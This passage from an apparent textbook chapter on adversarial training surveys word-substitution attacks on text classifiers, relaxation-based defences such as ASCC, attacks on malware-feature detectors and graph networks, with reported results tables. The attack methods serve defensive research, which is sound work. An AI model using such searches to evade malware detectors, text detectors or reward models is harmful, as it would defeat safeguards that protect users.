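Greedy search has a guarantee if the attacker's score is submodular. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The score is submodular if, for every $X \subseteq Y$ and every position $i$ outside $Y$,

$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y).$$

This is the diminishing-returns condition in symbols. The score also never falls as $S$ grows, because the attacker can leave any word unchanged. Together, these two properties guarantee that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain over the original sentence.

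The example above breaks the submodularity condition because change C adds 0.1 on its own but 1.2 once B is in place. Greedy search gains 0.4 out of a possible 1.3, or only 31%.

Lei and colleagues state two theorems about when text classifiers have submodular scores. One covers a recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates a memory after each one. The memory must be a single number, the weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. The concavity requirement excludes ReLU, and tanh, a common alternative, is concave only for positive inputs.

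The other theorem covers a convolutional network, which applies filters to windows of consecutive words and keeps each filter's highest response. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, the output weights aren't negative, the network has no dropout or softmax layer, and no allowed substitution lowers any filter's response.

These assumptions do not guarantee the result when a window covers more than one word. Suppose a single filter adds the values of the two words in each window. Both words in the first window have value 0 and a substitute with value 1. The second window totals 1.5 and has no substitutes. Replacing either word in the first window leaves the maximum over the windows at 1.5, but replacing both raises it to 2. The second swap adds 0.5 after the first but nothing alone. The result holds if each window is a single word and each word has only one substitute. With several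 substitutes, it can fail even for one-word windows, because the best substitute for a word can depend on which other words change.

Practical classifiers rarely meet such conditions, so the guarantee says little about how well greedy search does on them, which has to be measured.

### Attacking once or at every update

The loop at the start of this section is called online augmentation, because it attacks the current weights at every update. Offline augmentation takes less compute. It attacks a trained model once, adds the adversarial texts to the training set and trains a new model on the combined data.

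Lei and colleagues retrained classifiers with adversarial versions of 20% of their training texts. A recurrent classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 16.5% to 32.7% on fake news, from 31.1% to 50.1% on spam and from 30.0% to 46.7% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose in five of their six experiments. The retrained models still misclassified about half or more of the attacked texts.

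Offline examples go out of date as the weights change. Suppose "The film was slow" has a loss of 0.9 and "The film was boring" has a loss of 0.5, so the attack adds the first sentence to the training set. Training may then lower that sentence's loss to 0.2. An online attack would switch to "boring", which is now the worst substitute, but the offline training set still contains only "slow". Danskin's theorem also requires the worst input for the current weights, and an offline example is at best the worst input for an earlier model.

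### Comparing the two on the same substitutions

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared online and offline augmentation using the same lists of synonyms. They trained BERT on SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full reviews averaging 242 words), and the larger RoBERTa model on BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs).

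Their rules allowed changes to at most 10% of the words. A synonym had to keep the part of speech, stay close in meaning to the original as measured by a sentence encoder, and not make the text much less likely under the language model GPT-2. They made these rules stricter than those of TextFooler, a widely used attack, after seeing it replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. Graduate students labelled 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. On BoolQ, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%, so some of the altered paragraphs probably no longer supported the original answer.

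They also developed a new attack, BFF, which adds a shortcut to best-first search. At each step it tests a random synonym at every position to choose which word to replace, then tries all the synonyms for that word. An IMDB review has about 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so a step takes about 101 evaluations instead of the 350 needed to try every synonym of every word. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the attack can make about ten changes instead of fewer than three. Yang and colleagues had split their search in a similar way, but ranked the positions only once and then tried 500 words at each, which takes about 2,800 evaluations for five changes to a film review.

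In tests against ordinary models, BFF succeeded less often when it could not return to earlier sentences, especially on BoolQ. With budgets of up to 2,000 evaluations, it also succeeded less often when it extended two sentences at a time, because it used evaluations on less promising sentences.

The random methods draw sentences from the same allowed set. The offline version adds them to the training set without running the model. The online version draws 1,000 sentences per text, runs the model on all of them and trains on the worst. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test texts on which neither BFF nor TextFooler succeeds within 2,000 evaluations. Training time is given as a multiple of ordinary training time.

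| Training | Robust accuracy: SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time: SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offline, 1 random sentence per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Offline, 4 random sentences | 83.6% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Offline, 12 random sentences | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 6.3 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
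| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 3.0 | 56.1 | 8.6 |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 5.4 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Online, random | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 14.8 | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 3.9 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| Online, BFF | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 21.1 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

The clearest evidence for online attacks comes from TextFooler on IMDB, where online and offline training took almost the same time but robust accuracy was 67.4% with online attacks and 49.0% with offline ones. Online BFF did best on all three data sets. It changed accuracy on unaltered text very little, from 91.9% to 91.7% on SST-2, from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ.

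Ivgi and Berant emphasise that random sentences can do as well as offline search in about a tenth of the training time, though this saving applies to offline random sampling. On IMDB, four random sentences per text gave higher robust accuracy than either offline search in less than a tenth of the time. On BoolQ, however, offline TextFooler took less time than adding 12 random sentences and was only 1.5 points less robust. Online random sampling beat every offline method, but it was among the slowest methods because it always uses its full budget, whereas a search can stop as soon as it fools the model.

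An example found by BFF improves robustness more than a random one. On BoolQ, training with one BFF example per text gave 62.3% robust accuracy, compared with 52.2% for one random example. Random sampling catches up by adding many more examples, and choosing them takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model.

All the methods did about equally well on SST-2, where the average sentence has only about 28 allowed versions. An IMDB review has about $2\times10^{64}$ allowed versions, and the choice of method changed robust accuracy on IMDB by up to 30 points. Several of the slowest configurations were trained only once on the longer texts, so small differences on those texts may be due to chance. Repeated runs with random sentences on IMDB had standard deviations of one to two points, far less than the gap between online and offline TextFooler.

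Online BFF also improved robustness to a genetic attack, which evolves a population of sentences and was not used to train any of the models. Robust accuracy against this attack rose from 54.1% to 81.9% on IMDB and from 52.0% to 70.3% on BoolQ. The genetic attack drew on the same synonyms, so these results are evidence that the gains extend to new search methods, but they don't test new kinds of substitution.

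### A cheaper attack, repeated once per epoch

Yoo and Qi reduced the computation each attack needs and ran attacks less often. Their method, Attacking to Training (A2T), trains for one epoch on unaltered text and then for three with adversarial examples. Before each of those three epochs, it attacks the current model until it has adversarial versions of 20% of the training texts. The examples are at most one epoch old, so the method falls between offline and online augmentation.

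TextFooler decides which words to replace first by deleting each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right label changes, which takes one evaluation per word. A2T ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Yoo and Qi had evidence from an earlier benchmark, *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), that this ranking is the fastest and finds almost as many attacks. A2T then tries substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings and checks their meaning with DistilBERT, a small language model that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Changing only its ranking method reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988 seconds.

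They measured attack success rates on BERT before and after A2T training. Besides film and Yelp reviews, they used SNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
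| BAE (substitutes from a language model) | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS (substitutes from a dictionary) | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO (substitutes with shared sememes) | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The training worked well against A2T, the attack it used. Other attacks succeeded clearly less often on IMDB, but most still succeeded nearly as often as before on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI. A2T's low success rate is also partly due to its strict filters, which kept the rate below 54% even against ordinary BERT.

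Testing an adversarially trained model on old adversarial examples can make it look much safer than it is. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model classified 94% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler again on the trained model, it found different substitutions and succeeded on 66% of reviews.

Accuracy on unaltered text rose slightly in most cases, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDB. A variant that took its substitutes from a language model lowered accuracy, to 93.05% on IMDB and from 90.29% to 87.87% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that these substitutes often changed the meaning of the text, so the model learned from wrong labels. Attacking more than 20% of the IMDB texts did not make BERT more robust.

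### How strong the search has to be

A weak search is enough if it can find damaging sentences after checking only a few. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) tested this on tasks from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a library of 16 published attacks. Under the usual constraints, sophisticated optimisation did no better than the library's standard searches. Simple rules that picked neighbouring words without consulting the model also had substantial success, with about a tenth as many model queries. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict to compare searches meaningfully. The constraints allow so few substitutions that a better search has little left to find, as on SST-2.

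Training can also use sentences that don't have the highest possible loss, as long as their loss is high enough for the update to correct an error in the model. The model trains on each text several times, and an online search may find a different weakness each time.

When the set of allowed sentences is large, training with a weak search leaves weaknesses that a stronger search can find. Ivgi and Berant trained one IMDB model online with random sampling and another with BFF, and both had 87.0% robust accuracy when attacked with random sampling. When attacked with BFF, the model trained with random sampling fell to 68.5% and the one trained with BFF fell to 79.0%. Even 79.0% is an upper bound, because BFF kept causing more errors in ordinary IMDB models as its budget rose above 2,000 evaluations.

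### Evidence from larger models and newer tasks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how attack and defence change with computing power. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on tasks such as spam detection and film reviews. Their attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text rather than replacing words. It chooses the tokens using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search better known for attacks on chatbots.

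Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

In these experiments, attackers gained more than defenders from extra computation, so the attack success rate rose when both sides doubled theirs. This advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

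*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition on detecting machine-written text, shows how much easier it is to prepare for a known list of attacks. The two best teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts in a test set with many kinds of alteration. Detection rates were lowest for letters replaced with lookalike characters (49.2%), paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%). Synonyms and paraphrases remained difficult even though the teams had the code that produced them. The organisers did not optimise these alterations against each detector, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging synonyms could lower detection rates further.

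Two recent papers on word substitution, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), rely on computed bounds instead of a search. HotFlip is still in use for training in a neighbouring field. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied it to search engines and to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. These models output a score $s$ instead of a label, so the training penalises an altered text $x'$ that scores higher than the original:

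$$\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Tamber and colleagues use a single HotFlip step per text in training. Their test attack keeps 16 sentences at a time and tries 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 evaluations in total. They warn that testing with a smaller budget can make a model look more robust than it is. They also found that combining several kinds of adversarial training can protect a model better than using one kind alone, even against the attack which that one kind targets.

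## Replacing the discrete search with a continuous one

Searching over real sentences at every update makes training very slow. A relaxation replaces the finite list of allowed inputs, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, with a continuous set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ that contains all of them, so that training can take gradient steps instead. The highest loss can then only rise or stay the same:

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{z\in\mathcal{C}(x)} L(\theta,z,y)$$

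If the right-hand side is low, the model resists every input on the list. Gradient steps don't guarantee this, because they may stop at a point with a lower loss than the worst real input. A loose relaxation also trains the model on points that no attacker can submit, which can reduce accuracy. The methods below differ mainly in how closely the continuous set fits the real inputs.

### Balls around word embeddings

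Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, left the words alone and added a small vector to their embeddings. If $s$ is the list of all the embeddings in a text, laid end to end, and $g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y)$, the added vector is

$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If the loss is linear within a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, this step increases the loss the most of any change in that ball. It moves words with larger gradients further, whereas FGSM moves every number in the embeddings by the same amount. Suppose a text has two words, with gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The whole gradient has length 5, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the embeddings move by $(0.6,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$.

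A fixed radius means little unless the embeddings have a fixed scale. Embeddings are weights, so training can enlarge them. If all of them grow a hundredfold and the next layer's weights shrink by the same factor, the predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of length 1 has only a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescaled each coordinate of every embedding $v_k$:

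$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mu)^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. After this step, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training texts, however large the underlying weights become.

They presented the method as regularisation rather than as a defence, because an attacker cannot type a perturbed embedding. On IMDB, it reduced the test error of a recurrent network from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant that penalises changes in the prediction, and so can also use unlabelled reviews, reached 5.91%. Adversarial training also improved the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary network to the nineteenth.

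Later methods applied the idea to large pretrained language models while fine-tuning them for a particular task. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes $K$ gradient steps on the perturbation and uses the weight gradient from every step, not only the last:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s+\delta_t,y)$$

Each backward pass in FreeLB produces both the gradient for the next attack step and the gradient for the weights, so computing the weight gradient takes little extra computation. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8.

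*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest change in prediction within a small ball, much as TRADES does for images. Another term discourages large weight changes in a single update, because a large model fine-tuned on a small data set can easily overfit. SMART improved accuracy on several GLUE tasks.

These gains are in accuracy on unaltered text. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, training on perturbed embeddings helped much less against attacks that change the text than training on HotFlip examples did.

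### Why a ball fits a synonym list badly

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue that a ball either leaves out some substitutes or includes a lot of unnecessary space. They instead propose the convex hull of the substitutes' embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For two words the hull is the line segment between their embeddings, and for three it is usually a triangle.

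Suppose "dull" has the embedding $(0,0)$ and its substitutes "slow" and "boring" have $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. A ball centred on "dull" needs a radius of about 3.16 to reach both, which gives it an area of about 31.4. The smallest box around the three words with sides parallel to the axes has an area of 9, and the triangle with the words at its corners has an area of 4. The ball also contains $(-3,-1)$, which is as far from "dull" as "slow" is, but in the opposite direction. Any ball centred on "dull" that is small enough to exclude this point also excludes "slow".

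The difference grows with the number of dimensions. The hull of a word and eight substitutes has at most eight dimensions. If the embeddings have 300 dimensions, a ball extends in all of them, and most of its directions lead away from every substitute.

A hull still contains points that are not words, such as $(2,2)$, halfway between "slow" and "boring". The network's loss there may be higher than at any of the three words. If the substitutes are far apart, the hull is large and contains more such points.

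### Mixtures of real substitutes

Dong and colleagues call their method Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). It writes the perturbed embedding of word $i$ as a weighted average of the embeddings $v_{i1},\dots,v_{iT}$ of the word and its substitutes:

$$\hat v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{a_{ik}}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1 for any values of $a_{ij}$, so the attack can take gradient steps on $a_{ij}$ and stay in the hull without projection. Projecting onto the hull directly would be awkward because the hull changes shape whenever training updates the embeddings.

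To keep the mixtures close to real words, the attack subtracts a penalty for spread-out weights:

$$\max_{a}\; L(\theta,\hat v,y)-\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i),\qquad H(w_i)=-\sum_{j} w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one word has all the weight. With two words, it is 0.693 for an even split and 0.098 for a split of 0.98 and 0.02.

In the earlier example with "good" and "fine", the loss was 0.2 at both words and 1.2 halfway between them. With $\alpha=1$, the halfway point scores 0.51, which is still higher than either word. With $\alpha=3$, it scores −0.88, and gradient steps from any uneven mixture lead towards the nearer word. But too large a penalty stops the attack from exploring, and Dong and colleagues found that the attack then produced examples too weak for good training.

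The training loss adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and perturbed text, as in TRADES. The attack takes ten steps per batch, and training a small network on IMDB took about two hours on one GPU.

The table shows results on 1,000 IMDB reviews under two attacks that substitute real words, a genetic attack and PWWS. It compares ASCC with ordinary training, a word-level version of HotFlip, a ball around each word, and boxes with interval bounds (a way to compute an upper limit on the loss). The first three columns of results are for a recurrent network and the last three are for a convolutional one.

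| Training | Recurrent: unaltered | Genetic | PWWS | Convolutional: unaltered | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| HotFlip | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

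ASCC was the most robust against every attack. Training with the ball did far worse than the three methods that use the list of substitutes, even at the best of the several radii Dong and colleagues tried. One of those three, HotFlip, works with real words, so the important difference seems to be whether training uses the list, not whether its attack is continuous.

On SNLI, ASCC's lead was smaller. A simple model that adds up word embeddings reached 76.3% accuracy under the genetic attack with ASCC, compared with 75.0% with box bounds. Training and testing used the same substitution lists, so the results don't measure robustness to other substitutes.

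The entropy penalty contributed most on IMDB. At $\alpha=10$, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS and from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack.

ASCC also trains the embeddings differently. A ball perturbation is a fixed vector added to the original word's embedding, so the update doesn't change the substitutes' embeddings. In ASCC, every substitute in the mixture receives part of the gradient. To see how much of the robustness comes from the embeddings alone, Dong and colleagues froze ASCC's embeddings and trained a new recurrent network on them with standard training. It reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, while the same network with standard embeddings reached 7.9%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.5% to 84.1%.

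An extreme way to make synonyms look alike is to give them all the same embedding, so that the attacker's substitutions have no effect on the model. But "slow" can be a synonym of "dull" in one sense and of "gradual" in another. All three words then share an embedding, and the model can't distinguish "dull" from "gradual". Accuracy on IMDB with this grouping was 71.3%, whether or not there was an attack.

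Training can also start from a random mixture. In *Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that add up to 1. One parameter controls whether the weights are typically even or concentrated almost entirely on one word. Training then adjusts the sampled mixture with gradient steps to raise the loss. At test time, the method samples several mixtures of the input's words and combines the predictions as an ensemble.

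Dong and colleagues object that gradient steps can spread out weights that started out concentrated, whereas the entropy penalty acts throughout the attack. Their results without the penalty support this concern, but they did not test the Dirichlet method itself.

Random sampling of real sentences, without any gradient steps, was 46 points less robust than ASCC on IMDB in Dong and colleagues' experiments, although Ivgi and Berant had found random sentences quite useful on the same dataset. One likely reason is the size of the perturbation set. Ivgi and Berant's attacker could change 10% of the words, while Dong and colleagues' could change every word that has a substitute. The larger set contains an average of about $6^{108}$, or $10^{84}$, versions of each review, so a random one is unlikely to be among the worst for the model.

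### Why accuracy on unaltered text can rise

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but Miyato and colleagues' method, FreeLB and SMART all raised accuracy on text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* that the difference arises because text is discrete. Images with adversarial noise hardly ever occur in practice, but an adversarial text can be an ordinary typing mistake, so training on it helps with real inputs.

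They tested the idea by making images more like text. A generative network called VQGAN divides an image into patches, replaces each patch's embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of "visual words", and draws a new image from those entries. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so they use a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the redrawn image and applies it to the original as if the two were the same. After one gradient step, VQGAN converts the altered image to visual words again, and the classifier trains on the redrawn version.

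This method, Discrete Adversarial Training, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 76.52% for a 50-layer residual network and from 79.91% to 81.46% for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Under FGSM, a weak attack, the transformer's accuracy rose from 44.32% to 51.82%.

However, this explanation doesn't fit the results on text well. Miyato and colleagues' method, FreeLB and SMART all train models on embeddings that match no word. Typing mistakes can't produce such embeddings, so the gains from these methods must have another cause. Training on real substitutions doesn't always help either. HotFlip training improved accuracy on news articles in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, but word-level HotFlip training lowered accuracy on IMDB by 5.3 points in the table above.

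The image results don't isolate the effect of discreteness either. Mao and colleagues tested Pyramid AT, which perturbs pixels continuously at several scales, on the same transformer. It reached 81.68% on unaltered images, slightly more than their discrete method. They also found that, in statistics measured inside a network, their discrete examples were closer to clean images than ordinary adversarial examples were. That similarity, rather than discreteness itself, could explain the gain.

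The size of the perturbation may matter more than its discreteness. A small perturbation can act as a regulariser, which helps most when a large model has few training examples, as in fine-tuning. A large one forces the model to give the same answer to inputs that it would otherwise distinguish. This would explain why the same kind of ball raised accuracy for Miyato and colleagues but lowered it by 2.7 to 9.1 points for Dong and colleagues, who were looking for robustness. It also fits the MNIST image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, in which adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy. However, Miyato's and Dong's groups used different networks and training procedures, so a proper test would vary the size and discreteness of the perturbations separately on the same task.

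### Relaxing malware features and rounding them

Some discrete inputs are lists of yes-or-no features. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, described each Windows program by 22,761 such features. A feature is 1 if the program uses a particular Windows function and 0 if it does not. Their training framework, SLEIPNIR, lets the attacker add features but never remove them, because malware may need every function it already uses, while an extra unused one should do no harm:

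$$\mathcal{P}(x)=\{x'\in\{0,1\}^m : x'_j\ge x_j \text{ for every } j\}$$

A program that uses 100 functions therefore has $2^{22661}$ allowed versions. The search doesn't need an embedding because each feature can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, even though a fractional value such as 0.4 has no meaning in a file.

The attack starts at the original vector and takes 50 sign-gradient steps of 0.02, which is just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1. It then rounds every value, restores any feature that the original program had, and keeps the result only if its loss is higher than the original's.

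SLEIPNIR can round in two ways. Deterministic rounding uses the same threshold for every feature, such as 0.5, so values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 always become 1, 1 and 0. Randomised rounding draws a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. The same values then become 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model trains on a wider variety of examples.

Two other attacks flip bits directly, so every step produces a binary feature vector. The estimated increase in loss from flipping feature $j$ is $(1-2x_j)\,\partial L/\partial x_j$, which is HotFlip's estimate for a binary input. Bit gradient ascent flips every allowed feature whose estimated increase is at least $\|\nabla_x L\|_2/\sqrt{m}$, the root-mean-square size of the gradient's entries. Bit coordinate ascent flips only the feature with the largest estimated increase. Both attacks repeat their step 50 times and return the vector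 with the highest loss found.

Only malware goes through the attack during training, since the makers of harmless programs don't want a detector to flag them. With label 1 for malware and 0 for harmless programs, the objective for a batch of $r$ malicious and $q$ harmless programs is

$$\min_\theta\frac{1}{r+q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x_i)}L(\theta,x',1)+\sum_{i=r+1}^{r+q}L(\theta,x_i,0)\Big].$$

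Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on part of a collection of 38,000 programs, half of them malicious. They also included an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, which adds features that raise the network's score for "harmless". The table gives the share of test malware that each detector missed under each attack:

| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Grosse |
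|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Bit gradient | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| Bit coordinate | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

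Nearly every detector resisted the attack used in its own training, but only training with random rounding gave good protection against most of the other attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the variety of malware vectors it produced. They estimated that random rounding produced about four times as many distinct vectors as ordinary training. Bit coordinate ascent produced barely more than ordinary training, and its detector was nearly defenceless against the other four attacks.

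Random rounding lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.3%, but it changed the two error rates more. The detector missed 5.7% of unaltered malware instead of 8.1%, and it flagged 11.8% of harmless programs instead of 8.2%. Training on malware with many added features probably leads the detector to flag harmless programs with similar features.

The approach gave less protection when others tested it with more attacks. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar detector for Android apps and let the attacker also remove some features. On Drebin, a standard collection of apps, the detector caught 97.5% of malware altered with random rounding, but only 44.5% of malware altered with a version of PGD whose steps concentrate on the most influential feature. On a second collection, Malscan, detection fell from 99.2% to 6.0%. Sign-gradient steps change many features at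 once, so training on them may leave a detector open to attacks that change only a few.

### Searching for a distribution over real choices

Another way to make the problem continuous is to adjust the probability of each choice. He, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training*, give every position $i$ a distribution $\pi_i$ over its possible values and look for distributions whose samples have a high average loss:

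$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\Pr\big(x'\text{ differs from }x\text{ in more than }k\text{ places}\big)\le\delta$$

Suppose "dull", "slow" and "boring" give losses of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, and have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The expected loss is 0.74. Moving probability to "slow" raises it, up to 0.9 when "slow" is certain. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the expected loss is never higher than the highest loss real text can produce, whereas the loss at a point in a ball or hull can be.

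The difficulty is computing a gradient, since drawing a word at random is not a smooth operation. He and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise $g_j$ to the logarithm of each probability and divides by a temperature $\tau$:

$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_{ij}+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((\ln\pi_{ik}+g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

If the noise for the three words is 1.0, 0.2 and −0.3, a temperature of 1 gives the mixture $(0.37, 0.58, 0.05)$. A temperature of 0.1 gives about $(0.01, 0.99, 0.00)$, which is almost a real choice of "slow". At any temperature above zero, the model still processes a blend of words when it computes the gradient, so the steps towards the objective's maximum rely on unreal inputs even though the objective covers only real ones.

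They also replace the limit on the number of changes with a smooth penalty, the sum of $-\ln\pi_{i,x_i}$ over all positions, where $\pi_{i,x_i}$ is the probability of keeping the original value. A position that changes with probability 0.1 adds 0.105 to this sum, close to its expected number of changes (0.1), but one that changes with probability 0.9 adds 2.3. The penalty therefore favours many unlikely changes over a few near-certain ones, and the attack still has to discard samples with too many changes.

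After the search, the attack draws 100 samples and succeeds if any of them fools the model. The method saves the most time when each position has many possible values. On records from an intrusion-prevention system, which have 20 features with 1,103 possible values each, it succeeded in 94.6% of cases with a limit of five changes and took 6.5 seconds. A greedy search succeeded in 91.1% and took 43.2 seconds. On gene sequences, where each position has only five possible values, the greedy search took 0.9 seconds and the probabilistic attack took 1.4, and their success rates were nearly equal. A more exhaustive search took 8.3 seconds and succeeded in 90.9% of cases, compared with 84.7% for the probabilistic attack.

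He and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. A character-level news classifier trained this way was about ten points more robust than one trained with HotFlip. On IMDB, their method did slightly worse than ASCC. They point out that ASCC assumes similar words have nearby embeddings, which makes little sense for character swaps or system records.

Their experiments also give more direct evidence that the size of the perturbation affects ordinary accuracy, because the method and data stayed the same. As they relaxed the penalty for a recurrent network on IMDB, allowing larger perturbations, the genetic attack's success rate fell from 37.5% to 26.3%, while the error on unaltered reviews rose from 16.1% to 18.4%.

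### Adding and removing edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, for example papers linked by citations, partly by combining information from each node's neighbours. An attacker can add or remove links. Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, represent this with a variable $s_{uv}$ for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 otherwise. A flip removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. If $A_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, the altered graph is

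$$A'_{uv}=A_{uv}+(1-2A_{uv})\,s_{uv},\qquad \sum_{u<v}s_{uv}\le B,$$

where $B$ is the greatest number of flips allowed. Cora, a common citation graph with 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million pairs, so checking even all sets of two flips is impractical.

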